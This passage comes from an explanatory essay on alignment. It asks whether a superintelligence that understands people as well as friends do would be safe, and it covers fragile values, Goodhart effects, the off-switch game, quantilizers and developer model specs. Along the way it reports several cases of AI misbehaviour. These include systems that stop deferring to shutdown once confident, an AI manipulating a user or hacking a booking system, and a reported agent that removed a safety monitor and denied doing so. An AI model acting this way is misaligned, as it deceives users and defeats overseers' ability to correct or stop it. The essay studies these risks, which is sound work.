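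These ratings may accurately reflect how the conversations felt, but they don't measure effects on the rest of a person's life. The AI may also have influenced how people judge their friends. Those who used the sycophantic version felt almost as understood by it as by the people they knew, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for part of the drop in satisfaction. Their friendships may have been as good as before and only seemed worse compared with an AI that always agreed, but as with the disability paradox, we can't tell from the ratings alone.

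The drop was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. Other evidence on chatbots and well-being is mixed. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which an AI that fully agreed with people made them less willing to repair their relationships but more trusting of the AI. It also describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the kind of chatbot use people were assigned made no significant difference. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

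## Would a superintelligence that knew us like a friend be safe?

The AI systems in these experiments could flatter people or change which posts they saw, but they couldn't reshape the world. Alignment researchers worry most about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, because it might be able to. Nobody can run an experiment on one yet, so researchers argue from examples, analogies and simple models. One analogy is with friends. People trust their friends with their house keys, their children and sometimes their medical treatment, even though friends judge each other's well-being with only moderate accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether a superintelligence that understood people as well as their friends do would deserve the same trust.

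### Losing one value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human value is fragile. People have many values, and he thinks several are so essential that an AI lacking just one of them would create a future worth almost nothing.

His best-known example is boredom. Suppose an AI shared nearly every human value but didn't mind repetition. It might work out the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Or suppose it valued the feelings people enjoy but not what those feelings are about. It could fill the future with minds that feel they have made a discovery or found love but have done neither, as in Nozick's experience machine. Like a care system that neglects the father's autonomy, each AI leaves out something people value, but here the omission would affect the whole future.

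Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of trying new things need not make a capable AI develop boredom, because an efficient system tries them only while it expects to find something better, then sticks with the best it has found. One reader objected that if AIs had to compete in a changing world, only those that kept learning would stay powerful. Competition might well preserve learning as a means to an end, but the winners wouldn't necessarily enjoy variety for its own sake.

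Yudkowsky doesn't think that every lost value would be fatal, but he has suggested that small changes to a value can do great harm, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes in *An Even Deeper Atheism*. Yudkowsky expects that if an AI started with an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and someone began to alter it at random, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is a version of Goodhart's law. Two measures that agree on familiar options may be unrelated over the enormous range a superintelligence could search. The future that scores highest on the AI's measure would then be no better, by human standards, than one picked at random. Gui and colleagues proved something similar for long searches with heavy-tailed errors, but how bad a random pick is depends on the options. A random choice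 among treatments that doctors already consider reasonable is still reasonable, while a random arrangement of all the matter in the universe is almost certainly worthless.

Carlsmith cautions that this isn't a proof, which would have to show when and why the two measures diverge. For example, when errors follow a bell curve, a longer search keeps finding better options.

### Other people's values

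Alignment researchers often illustrate a worthless goal with an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. Carlsmith asks whether, if Yudkowsky is right, most people are paperclippers to one another. The argument also applies to people. If slightly wrong values ruin the future under extreme optimization, a person with the same power would ruin it for everyone whose values differed slightly from theirs.

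People do disagree about Yudkowsky's own examples. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of a perfect experience, or life in an experience machine. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it.

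Carlsmith borrows an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city. Passengers can take any line until the tracks divide, but then the trains go to opposite sides of the map.

Yudkowsky expects AIs to end up with strange values partly because experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI that thought through its messy, conflicting goals could settle on any of many consistent sets of values. Carlsmith points out that people have messy, conflicting goals too. Taken to its limit, the argument would give people reason to oppose even their own later selves, since reading a book or falling in love can change what someone values.

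Perhaps people's values would converge if everyone thought carefully for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Or people's selfish wishes may be easy to satisfy, which would leave most of the universe for more generous goals. But if having such wishes would make people safe, developers could try to give an AI goals that are just as easy to satisfy.

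Carlsmith thinks the argument that other people are paperclippers rests on premises that are open to question, and that a great many people would create a future far better than paperclips. He leaves open how fragile value is, but suggests treating the differences between people as evidence. If those differences turn out not to be fatal under extreme optimization, some errors in an AI's values may not be either.

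More accurate judgment wouldn't solve the problem Carlsmith describes. People in the life-story study differed in which lives they truly preferred. If differences like that were fatal, an AI that copied one person's values perfectly would still be a disaster for many others. So either nobody could safely hold a superintelligence's power, or some differences in values do much less harm than losing boredom altogether.

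### Getting a value slightly wrong

Katja Grace doubts that Yudkowsky's examples are typical, because each one leaves out a value entirely. That is the kind of mistake a person might make when trying to write down everything that matters. Someone who described a human face from memory might forget the nostrils, but a system that had learned from thousands of pictures would not. It would make milder mistakes, and most of the faces it generated would look convincing. Grace expects an AI that learned about human flourishing from examples to make milder mistakes too.

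But how mild a mistake is depends on who measures it. John Wentworth replied to Grace that two futures may seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in the AI's representation of the world. Conversely, an AI could treat two futures as nearly the same when one is wonderful and the other is empty. A system that maximizes a score also tends to find the flaws in it. Image classifiers, for example, are usually accurate, but deliberate changes to a picture can make them misclassify it even when those changes wouldn't fool a person.

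Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, draws a more hopeful lesson from the same classifiers. They don't sort pictures quite as people do, but they may still be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they learned from. An AI with strange motivations might be similarly reliable.

The comparison works best for an AI that deals with situations as they arise. An AI that searches every possible future for the highest score is more like the person who alters the picture. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky that strange motivations could be safe, but he thinks relying on them to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power over people would be extremely dangerous.

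Grace also argues that a small error is most dangerous if an AI takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep changing them and building new ones. Corporations and other powerful organizations already have goals that differ from most people's, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in check. The outcome depends on whether people can correct AI systems faster than those systems gain influence. Grace thinks that by the time AI makes most decisions, its values might be good enough to produce a wonderful future, if not the best one imaginable.

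Nobody knows how those speeds compare, and the same error becomes more dangerous as AI improves. As with the care system that scored only comfort, a stronger search is more likely to find ways to raise one good thing at the expense of the rest, so a stronger system needs a more accurate picture of what people value to be equally safe. Stronger systems are also better at learning what people value, but it isn't obvious whether that ability will improve faster than their search.

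### Fragile to what?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks that people who argue about whether value is fragile are often answering different questions. Turner defines fragility as how much worse the future gets when the goals that shape it change slightly. This depends on which goals change, how they change, and what happens next. One person may imagine a single AI that takes over and maximizes a fixed score, while another imagines many AIs that people partly control. They could agree about how far an AI's values are from human values and still disagree about whether value is fragile.

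How much harm a system's flawed goals do depends partly on the society it enters. Turner suggests that recommender systems with the same flaws in their goals would have done less harm if they had arrived in a society that already managed the effects of such technology well.

Wentworth prefers to leave the surroundings out and ask which changes to a person's values move the best reachable future to a bad one. He offers a simple model, though he says it has a long list of problems. Start from the state of the world that is best for someone, and let d₁, d₂ and so on be the distances by which the AI's favourite state misses it in different directions. Close to the best state,

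loss ≈ ½ × (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where each λ measures how sharply the person's well-being falls in that direction. The squares appear because well-being is flat at its peak, so a very small step in any direction costs almost nothing.

Suppose an AI caring for the father is wrong by 1 unit about both the colour of his room, which has a λ of 0.02, and the dose of a strong sedative, which has a λ of 20. He loses 0.01 points from the wrong colour and 10 from the wrong dose. If the AI halves its mistake about the dose, the loss from the dose falls to 2.5. In this model, value is fragile in some directions and robust in others, and an AI that can change only the room's colour is safe even if it chooses badly.

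The formula supports Grace if learning from examples shifts the AI's favourite future only slightly, but it doesn't apply if that future is completely different. An AI could be almost exactly right about every good future and still prefer an empty one, just as the railway agent preferred the crash.

### The superintelligent friend

Rohin Shah, who summarized research for the Alignment Newsletter, compared AI to friends in an online exchange with Gordon Worley, another alignment researcher. Shah wrote that he and his friends are all confused about human values, but that he considers them more or less aligned with him. He thought it would be broadly fine if AI systems were like his friends but superintelligent.

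Worley answered that friends are safe only because they optimize weakly. With far more power, they would push so hard towards what they thought was good that their small misunderstandings would matter. Shah then asked whether the world would be better or worse off if a friend became ten times as intelligent, or could stop time for everyone else while working on a laptop. Worley thought it would be worse off, because people fail at a lot of what they try, so their good and bad effects mostly cancel, but a more effective person with slightly wrong ideas could do serious harm.

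Worley's evidence came from rulers he thought meant well, including Joseph Stalin when he forced Soviet farmers into collectives. Shah had expected to doubt that such rulers were well-intentioned or could impose their decisions. Julius Nyerere may be a better example of good intentions gone wrong, but he had more power than an ordinary person rather than ten times the intelligence. Worley conceded that his comparison was imperfect, because a more intelligent person can also foresee consequences better.

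Shah asked Worley whether people should then want their friends to be less intelligent, since it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best one. Worley accepted much of this. He thought humanity would be safer from itself if everyone were less intelligent, and noted that a chimpanzee that wants a lot of bananas is in no danger of making its species extinct. Shah believed that a well-intentioned superintelligence could make mistakes, but that it was unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe and should do more good than harm overall. He also complained that Worley kept asserting, without argument, that such a system would fail because of Goodhart's law.

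The studies of human judgment give Worley some support. Friends misjudge each other too often for accuracy to be what makes them safe. Something else must keep their mistakes small. Plausible explanations are that friends have limited power, that they feel affection for each other, and that people can refuse their help.

However, Shah's friend differs from a system with a fixed score. If a developer trains a model to judge well-being as accurately as a friend and then searches for whatever it rates highest, making the search more powerful doesn't change the model's judgments. A friend who became more intelligent would understand people better as well as plan better. She might notice pain she used to miss, or realize that a pleasure would soon fade. But greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily change what she cared about. If she believed comfort mattered far more than freedom, she might just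 become better at making people comfortable.

Shah also knows more about his friends than their behavior. He has a general idea of how people work, and expects them to feel much as he would in the same situation. He would want similar knowledge of an AI, such as what its training rewards and how it answered questions early on, when it was still easy to understand. Worley doubted that even this would close the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

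### What GPT-4 knew

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that newer evidence should make people more optimistic. It looks back at stories that MIRI's researchers had used to explain their fears. In one, a man asks a genie to get his mother away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In another, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett took these stories to mean that it would be hard to give a machine a full description of what people want.

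By then, OpenAI had released GPT-4, which usually did what people meant and could tell good outcomes from bad ones roughly as well as an average person. Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. But it seemed new to him that people could use GPT-4's knowledge directly, by describing an outcome and asking whether it was good, long before superintelligence existed. He thought future models would provide an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgment.

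Barnett anticipated the objection that avoiding catastrophe requires better than human-level moral judgment. He thought that standard was unreasonable and inconsistent with what MIRI had written. In the story of the burning building, Yudkowsky had said that a person's brain contains all the judgments the genie would need. If so, a model that could reproduce those judgments would solve this part of the problem.

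Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the story. He said the complexity of human wishes matters because developers have to build all of it into an AI's goals, which is much harder than getting the AI to predict it. He had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. Another critic compared GPT-4 to a stranger on the telephone, arguing that a program could call a random number and ask whoever answered what was good without solving any part of the alignment problem. A defender answered that a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the AI's own reasoning.

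Barnett also addresses the worry that GPT-4 knew what was right without caring about it. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he grants that its apparent ethics could be fake, but thinks it more plausible that good behaviour carries over from training to new situations. He also grants that this doesn't show smarter AIs will be easy to align.

In the discussion of Barnett's post, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current language models care about people's preferences. He questioned whether more powerful models would still do so if they also cared about other things, met new situations, or faced much stronger optimization. His doubt seems reasonable, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to exploit a few susceptible users despite its earlier safety training.

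Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the standard of human-level judgment. He didn't think ordinary people could directly identify goals that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, so a model that matched their answers couldn't do it either. People can tell that a woman in labour needs to get to hospital, but they have never had to write down a goal that remains good however hard something pursues it.

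Barnett describes the task both as specifying a function that an AI could optimize safely and as specifying one that judges outcomes about as an ordinary person would. He treats these as the same task, but a function can meet the second description without meeting the first. For example, Gao and colleagues found that reward models that had worked well at first stopped doing so under strong optimization.

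Barnett was probably right that machines can learn to judge ordinary cases as well as humans do. GPT-5.4 did well in the life-story study. But the stories came from researchers, not from a search for whatever the model would rate highest.

### Where the two sides disagree

Nobody in this debate claims that an AI's values must match human values exactly in every case, or that any approximate match will do. The disagreement comes down to four points:

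| Point of dispute | Small errors are fatal if… | Small errors are tolerable if… |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the errors | The AI's favourite future is one that people would find terrible or empty | Its favourite future is close to one that people would choose |
| Strength of optimization | It searches every possible future for the highest score | It chooses among fairly familiar options |
| Correction | It takes control suddenly and for good | People can fix its mistakes faster than its influence grows |
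| Meaning of "safe" | Safe means close to the best possible future | Safe means avoiding catastrophe |

Researchers have some evidence about how the errors are distributed, such as the light-tailed scores that Kwa and colleagues found in reward models, but only for systems far weaker than a superintelligence. How strongly a system optimizes and how likely its errors are to be corrected depend partly on what developers build and how quickly they release it. Experiments can't settle what "safe" should mean.

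### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching the best future

Yudkowsky's practical standard is lower than his remarks about fragility suggest. He says he isn't asking for an AI with perfect values, only for one that won't almost certainly kill everyone, in a passage quoted by Barnett. An AI could easily meet that standard and still waste most of the future's potential value.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill and published by the research group Forethought, is about how much such a superintelligence might waste. They set human extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve at 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between those two. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it is worth more than 0.9.

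Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a future that would delight most people. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all of them very happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. They argue that this future could still be worth less than half as much as the best one. It might be far too small, if a galaxy full of flourishing lives is billions of times better than a single solar system. Or its people might mistreat digital minds, if these exist and their welfare matters.

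Even an AI that agreed perfectly with everyone alive could be wrong about what well-being is, because it would share their mistakes. Today, hedonists, desire theorists and believers in objective goods mostly agree about how to help someone, because money, health and education are useful on every theory. But a very advanced civilization could build beings that feel constant bliss and have no freedom, friendships or growth. A future full of such beings would lose almost everything of value if objective goods are what matters, whereas if only pleasure matters, a future full of rich, varied human lives would waste resources that could have produced far more bliss.

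Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than a sum. The difference is large even with five factors, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Scores on five factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| All 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Four at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Four at 1, one at 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

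If value works like this, Yudkowsky is right that losing a single factor can be fatal, and Grace is right that mild errors leave a good deal of value, though several mild errors can add up to a large loss. When Moorhouse and MacAskill draw the five scores at random, a future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

They also argue that most plausible moral views set a high bar. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society that fills only our galaxy achieves one part in 20 billion of what is possible. The bar can also be high on views that limit how much good there can be. Suppose one happy solar system gets more than halfway to that limit, and bad things count in the same way. If even one part in 10²² of a civilization spread over 10²² stars is bad, that one solar system's worth of bad cancels more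 than half of the greatest possible good.

A reader could take such results as a reason to doubt the moral views rather than the futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. If it is correct, people should prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Anyone who would refuse that gamble values those futures more than the argument allows, and has less reason to worry about an AI that fails to bring about the very best future.

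A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit either. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed for them. The argument in *No Easy Eutopia* concerns futures in which nobody tries much harder than today to bring about the best outcome, so it doesn't show that an AI would fail if it tried harder.

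Whether a superintelligence with a friend's understanding would be safe therefore depends partly on the standard for safety. The happy world of a hundred billion people would avoid catastrophe and be a vast improvement on the present, but it might still fall far short of the best possible world. Grace's optimism depends on people's ability to correct AI systems, but that ability might not help with this shortfall. People can fix a mistake only if they notice it, and people who were free, healthy and content might never think that anything was missing.

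## Can asking, deferring or holding back make up for the errors?

An AI that judges people's well-being only moderately well could ask them what they want, let them overrule it, or keep to options that people already use, rather than act on its judgment alone.

### Asking instead of imagining

People who want to understand someone better often try to imagine being in that person's place. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether this improves accuracy. About two thirds of the 336 people surveyed expected it to. In 25 experiments, the researchers told some participants to imagine the other person's perspective and gave others no such instruction. Participants read emotions from photographs, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, or predicted which films, jokes and activities a partner or stranger would like. Overall, those who imagined the other person's perspective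 were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. They tended to rely less on their own point of view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

The last experiment also tested the effect of asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 statements of opinion on a seven-point scale. Some could use any strategy they liked, and some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life. Others spent those five minutes asking their partner about either half or all of the statements.

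| What the predictor did | Correlation with the partner's answers | Exact answers out of 20 | Exact answers they thought they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 0.65–0.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

These correlations compare one person's answers to different statements, so they are closer to what an optimizer needs than a ranking of different people. Asking about everything would raise agreement on evenly split yes/no questions from about 67% to 80%, by the arcsine conversion. Each group had only about 21 couples, but the effect of asking was large.

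People who had asked their partners were more accurate than those who hadn't, but only on the statements the couple had discussed. The researchers had chosen statements with unrelated answers, so learning one answer was little help in predicting the others. This lack of carryover may help explain why earlier conversations rarely make surrogates more accurate.

People hardly noticed how much asking had helped them. Their confidence was about the same whether they had asked about everything or nothing, and it was unrelated to their accuracy. If a system relied on people to know when they needed to ask, they would often not ask.

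An AI could ask far more questions than a spouse, but people have limited time to answer. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, searching a million options takes at least half a million comparisons. At the couples' pace of 20 questions in five minutes, answering that many would take 87 days without a break. So a system would have to use its own judgment to choose a shortlist to ask about.

Asking people also can't correct mistakes in their answers. Someone who expects a new car to make her happy for years will say so when asked. A system could ask people how they feel now instead of how they expect to feel, and ask again when their situation changes. A woman in labour can report her pain much more accurately than she could have predicted it a month before.

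Asking questions can also influence the answers. Couples who had discussed every statement agreed with each other more than other couples, perhaps because the person asking had moved towards the partner's view. An AI could have a stronger effect. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines a user who asks a system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system persuades her that she wants to eat somewhere else instead of telling her that it can't make the booking. She gets a table and gives the system a good rating.

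And some people can't answer at all, such as the father who had a stroke, a baby, or someone with advanced dementia.

### Letting people say no

A system could also make its own plan but let a person stop it. One worry is that a system with a goal has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a system may have a reason to keep its off switch if it is trying to help someone and isn't sure what that person wants.

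"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose a care system is considering moving a woman to a new home. It believes the move has a 60% chance of raising her well-being by 10 points and a 40% chance of lowering it by 10.

| What the system does | If the move is good | If the move is bad | Average |
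|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her without asking | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Drops the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets her decide, and she is always right | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Lets her decide, and she is right 68% of the time | +6.8 | −3.2 | 2.8 |

The system does best by letting the person decide, because it learns from her refusal. It needs no separate instruction to respect her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always decides correctly, letting her decide is never worse than acting or giving up, and is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad.

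People don't always decide correctly, though. Let p be the chance, in the system's view, that the move is good, and let a be the chance that the woman decides correctly. With equal stakes on both sides,

average if she decides = 10 × (a + p − 1),

average if the system moves her = 10 × (2p − 1).

When the system thinks a move is more likely good than bad, letting the person decide is better only if her chance of being right (a) is greater than the system's probability that the move is good (p). A system that is 90% sure will therefore overrule someone who is right 68% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch.

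This result weakens the hope that uncertainty will keep powerful systems under control, because an AI has less reason to defer to people as it gets better at judging what is good for them. Higher stakes help somewhat. If a bad move would lose the woman 100 points instead of 10, the system should let her decide whenever it is between about 82% and 96% sure that the move is good. If it is less sure, it should drop the plan.

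Developers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a system does less good when it has too little confidence in its own judgment, and that this loss grows with the number of options it has. They also assumed that the person's decision is the system's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another source, the system might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself.

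Their model of human error is also mild, since people in it mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's behavior for any beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

### Wrong models of people

To learn from someone's decisions, a system needs a model of how those decisions relate to what is good for the person affected. Suppose a system estimates that a treatment is equally likely to be worthwhile or too painful, and it asks the patient's healthy relative whether to approve it. Because she underestimates pain, she approves 90% of worthwhile treatments and 80% of those that are too painful. Her approval should therefore raise the system's estimate that the treatment is worthwhile only from 50% to 53%. If the system's model wrongly predicts that she would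 approve just 20% of the too painful ones, the estimate will rise to 82%.

Dragan, who leads work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes several ways such mistakes can teach a system the wrong goal. People may not see what the system did. If it gets a user a table at a full restaurant by hacking into the booking system and replacing someone else's name with hers, she may approve because she sees only the booking. Some things, such as persuasion, may also be good in small amounts but bad in large ones. Teachers need to persuade pupils of some things, so a system trained on ordinary lessons might learn that more persuasion is always better.

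Dragan thinks it helps if a system stays uncertain about the goal. A system that has learned that a little persuasion is good shouldn't conclude anything about whether a lot of persuasion is good. But uncertainty doesn't help in the same way when people's feedback is biased. A system that has seen thousands of relatives approve painful treatments has plenty of evidence, but without a correct model of the relatives' bias, more evidence will only make it surer of the wrong answer.

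### Errors about uncertainty

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, raises a deeper objection. It distinguishes what people really value (V), the formal target that developers give the AI (T) and the AI's current estimate of that target (U). A cautious AI allows for the possibility that U differs from T by asking questions and avoiding options it is unsure about. Learning this way brings U closer to T, but it does not bring T closer to V.

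Suppose developers define an AI's target, T, as what human brains want most. While the AI knows little about brains, it listens when people tell it to stop, because their protests are evidence about T. Later it scans a brain in detail and concludes that giving everyone heroin would best meet the target. It is now certain about T, so protests no longer change its mind, just as it becomes powerful enough to do real harm.

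A search can also find mistakes in the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty. Suppose a system asks permission whenever it is less than 95% sure that an option is good. It knows how reliable its judgment is for almost every option, but for one in 10,000, it is certain the option is excellent when it isn't. A long search will probably include one of these options, and the system will carry it out without asking.

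Making the AI permanently unsure creates other problems. If nothing can reduce its uncertainty, it can't learn from a person's protest. If it avoids everything that might be bad, it may never act, and its developers may switch off the caution in situations that seem safe. Arbital concedes that nobody has stated exactly when the curse applies, and that it needn't apply when errors follow a bell curve.

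Alex Turner answered this argument with an example about his brother. Turner doesn't perfectly understand what his brother wants, but he doesn't believe a much more intelligent version of himself would give his brother a terrible future. He would also expect a good future if his brother were the superintelligent one. If imperfect care always led to disaster under strong optimization, both expectations would have to be wrong.

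Turner accepts that if he rated an enormous number of plans and followed the highest-rated one, the result might be worse than doing nothing. But he knows this, so he wouldn't choose plans that way. An agent that cares about someone can account for its own fallibility when deciding how hard to search.

Turner's argument is a good reply to the claim that any imperfection is fatal. It is less reassuring about a system whose developers have built a search around a fixed judge, because such a system cannot control how it searches. The evidence is also weak, because Turner relies on imagining what he would do with powers no one has had. People predict their own behaviour badly even in ordinary situations, like the students who wrongly thought they would dance for $5. Turner later called the presentation of his argument somewhat confused.

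### Keeping to the ordinary range

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a way to build such restraint into a system's choices, called a quantilizer. It ranks the options that people ordinarily choose, then picks at random from a top fraction of them instead of taking the best. Within that fraction, its chance of picking an option is proportional to how often people choose it.

If q is 1%, each option in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as before, and every other option becomes impossible. So no kind of harm can become more than 100 times as common. In general,

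expected harm ≤ (expected harm of ordinary behaviour) / q.

If one patient in 10,000 ordinarily receives a disastrous treatment, at most 1% will under this quantilizer. This limit holds even if the system's judgments are worthless, whereas the guarantee based only on a correlation of 0.54 fails when there are more than five options.

The next table applies quantilizers to the earlier judge with a correlation of 0.95, who gives very high scores to one disastrous option in 10,000. Values are in standard deviations above an average ordinary option.

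| Options the system picks from | Chance of a disastrous option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Top 0.01% | Nearly 100% | −10.0 |

Best-of-n limits harm in a similar way, because it never makes an option more than n times as likely as a single random draw would. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 options averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% averages 2.67. The quantilizer therefore scores slightly better for the same limit on harm.

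The limit is less reassuring when a system decides for many people or makes many decisions in a row. If a billion patients use the quantilizer that picks from the top 1%, up to 10 million could suffer disastrous treatments, compared with 100,000 under ordinary care. If a system chooses ten successive insulin doses, each from the top half of ordinary doses, it can make some sequences 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as under ordinary care. To keep the limit at two, it would have to choose from the top half of whole courses of treatment.

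Developers more often use a penalty. They have the system maximize

average score − λ × departure from ordinary behaviour,

where a larger λ makes it more cautious. With the most common measure of departure, the solution is to multiply each option's ordinary probability by e^(score/λ) and rescale. This is the same formula as in the railway example, with k equal to 1/λ. Setting λ at 1 there prevents most of the crashes that strong optimization would cause, but it can't make the agent's judgments useful.

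This kind of penalty protects poorly against rare options with extremely high scores, because an option's probability grows exponentially with its score. With λ at 1, the judge in the table above would choose a disastrous option about 2.4% of the time, and the average true value of its choices would be only about 0.7. The quantilizer that picks from the top 1% does better on both measures. Penalizing χ² instead makes an option's probability grow linearly with its score, which limits the effect of extreme scores. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend applying this penalty to the situations a system brings about, not just to its individual actions. That would help with the insulin system, whose individual doses looked normal.

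All of these methods give up unusually good options. If errors follow a bell curve, a judge with a correlation of 0.54 gains 2.63 standard deviations by picking the best of a million options, but only 1.44 by picking at random from the top 1%. With a perfect judge, the gain drops by more, from 4.86 to 2.67. A quantilizer also chooses only things that people already do, so it can't discover a new treatment.

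Arbital adds that a strong search might exploit mistakes in the definition of caution itself. For instance, if developers define ordinary care by the drugs that doctors prescribe but leave out the doses, a system could stay within the definition and still kill someone.

### Consent, trial and exit

People can refuse a friend's suggestion, or try it and stop. The same arrangement could make an inaccurate AI much less harmful.

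Suppose a system is right 68% of the time when it suggests a new daily routine. A good routine adds 10 points to a person's well-being for each year they follow it, and a bad one subtracts 10. If everyone has to keep the new routine for five years, the average gain is 18 points. If those with a bad routine go back to their old one after a month, and the others keep the new one for five years, the average gain is almost 34. The system is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second each mistake lasts a month instead of five years.

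People who leave can also try again. If each new suggestion has an independent 68% chance of being right, only about 3% of people will still have a bad routine after three attempts. But the chances won't be independent if the system has misunderstood something about a person. It may keep suggesting versions of the same mistake, and she would do better to ask someone else.

Consent can prevent harm, but it depends on people predicting how a plan will affect them. A woman can refuse a plan she expects to hate, but she may accept one whose drawbacks she can't imagine. If she can leave the plan later, she can judge it from experience, which is usually a better guide. Departures also inform the system's operators, because if thousands of people with the same illness abandon a treatment, the model's predictions for that illness are probably wrong in some way. Nyerere's officials lost this kind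 of warning when they stopped farmers from leaving the villages.

Several conditions have to hold for exit to work:

- **The old option must still exist.** Nobody can go back to a house that officials have burned down, or undo an amputation.
- **The harm must show in time.** People who take up a pleasant but isolating habit may feel fine for months. Others may leave too early, before they have got used to a change that would have suited them.
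- **The person must still want to leave when it is bad for her.** Someone on Parfit's drug could stop whenever she liked, but every morning she would want more.
- **The operator must not turn staying into a target.** A system rewarded for keeping people could do so by making it harder to leave.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers have adopted versions of these remedies as rules for their models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company asks models to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a case. But it considers instructions ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),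 one of the five values that now organize the document is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The Spec also gives an example, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), of a user who wants to send an angry email that he might later regret. The model can point this out and help him reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under this rule, even a model that perfectly predicted people's considered choices would have to let them choose.

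The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also covers oversight in more detail. KIberblick reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) that a model should stay open to correction, make errors and risks visible, and not get around monitoring or shutdown. However, the Spec has become formally more permissive about side effects. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the principle of controlling them, which nobody could do before.

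Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also gives human oversight a high priority. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic chose this because its models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

These rules against undermining oversight apply even when the model is confident, whereas the robot in the off-switch game defers only while its confidence is lower than the person's reliability. The rules therefore also cover cases where the model's confidence is misplaced. That makes them a better answer to Arbital's objection, provided that the model follows them.

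Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before publishing the new version, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Training models to follow the rules can also reward them for only appearing to obey.

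### Which errors each remedy covers

| Error | Asking | A veto | Holding back | Trial and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
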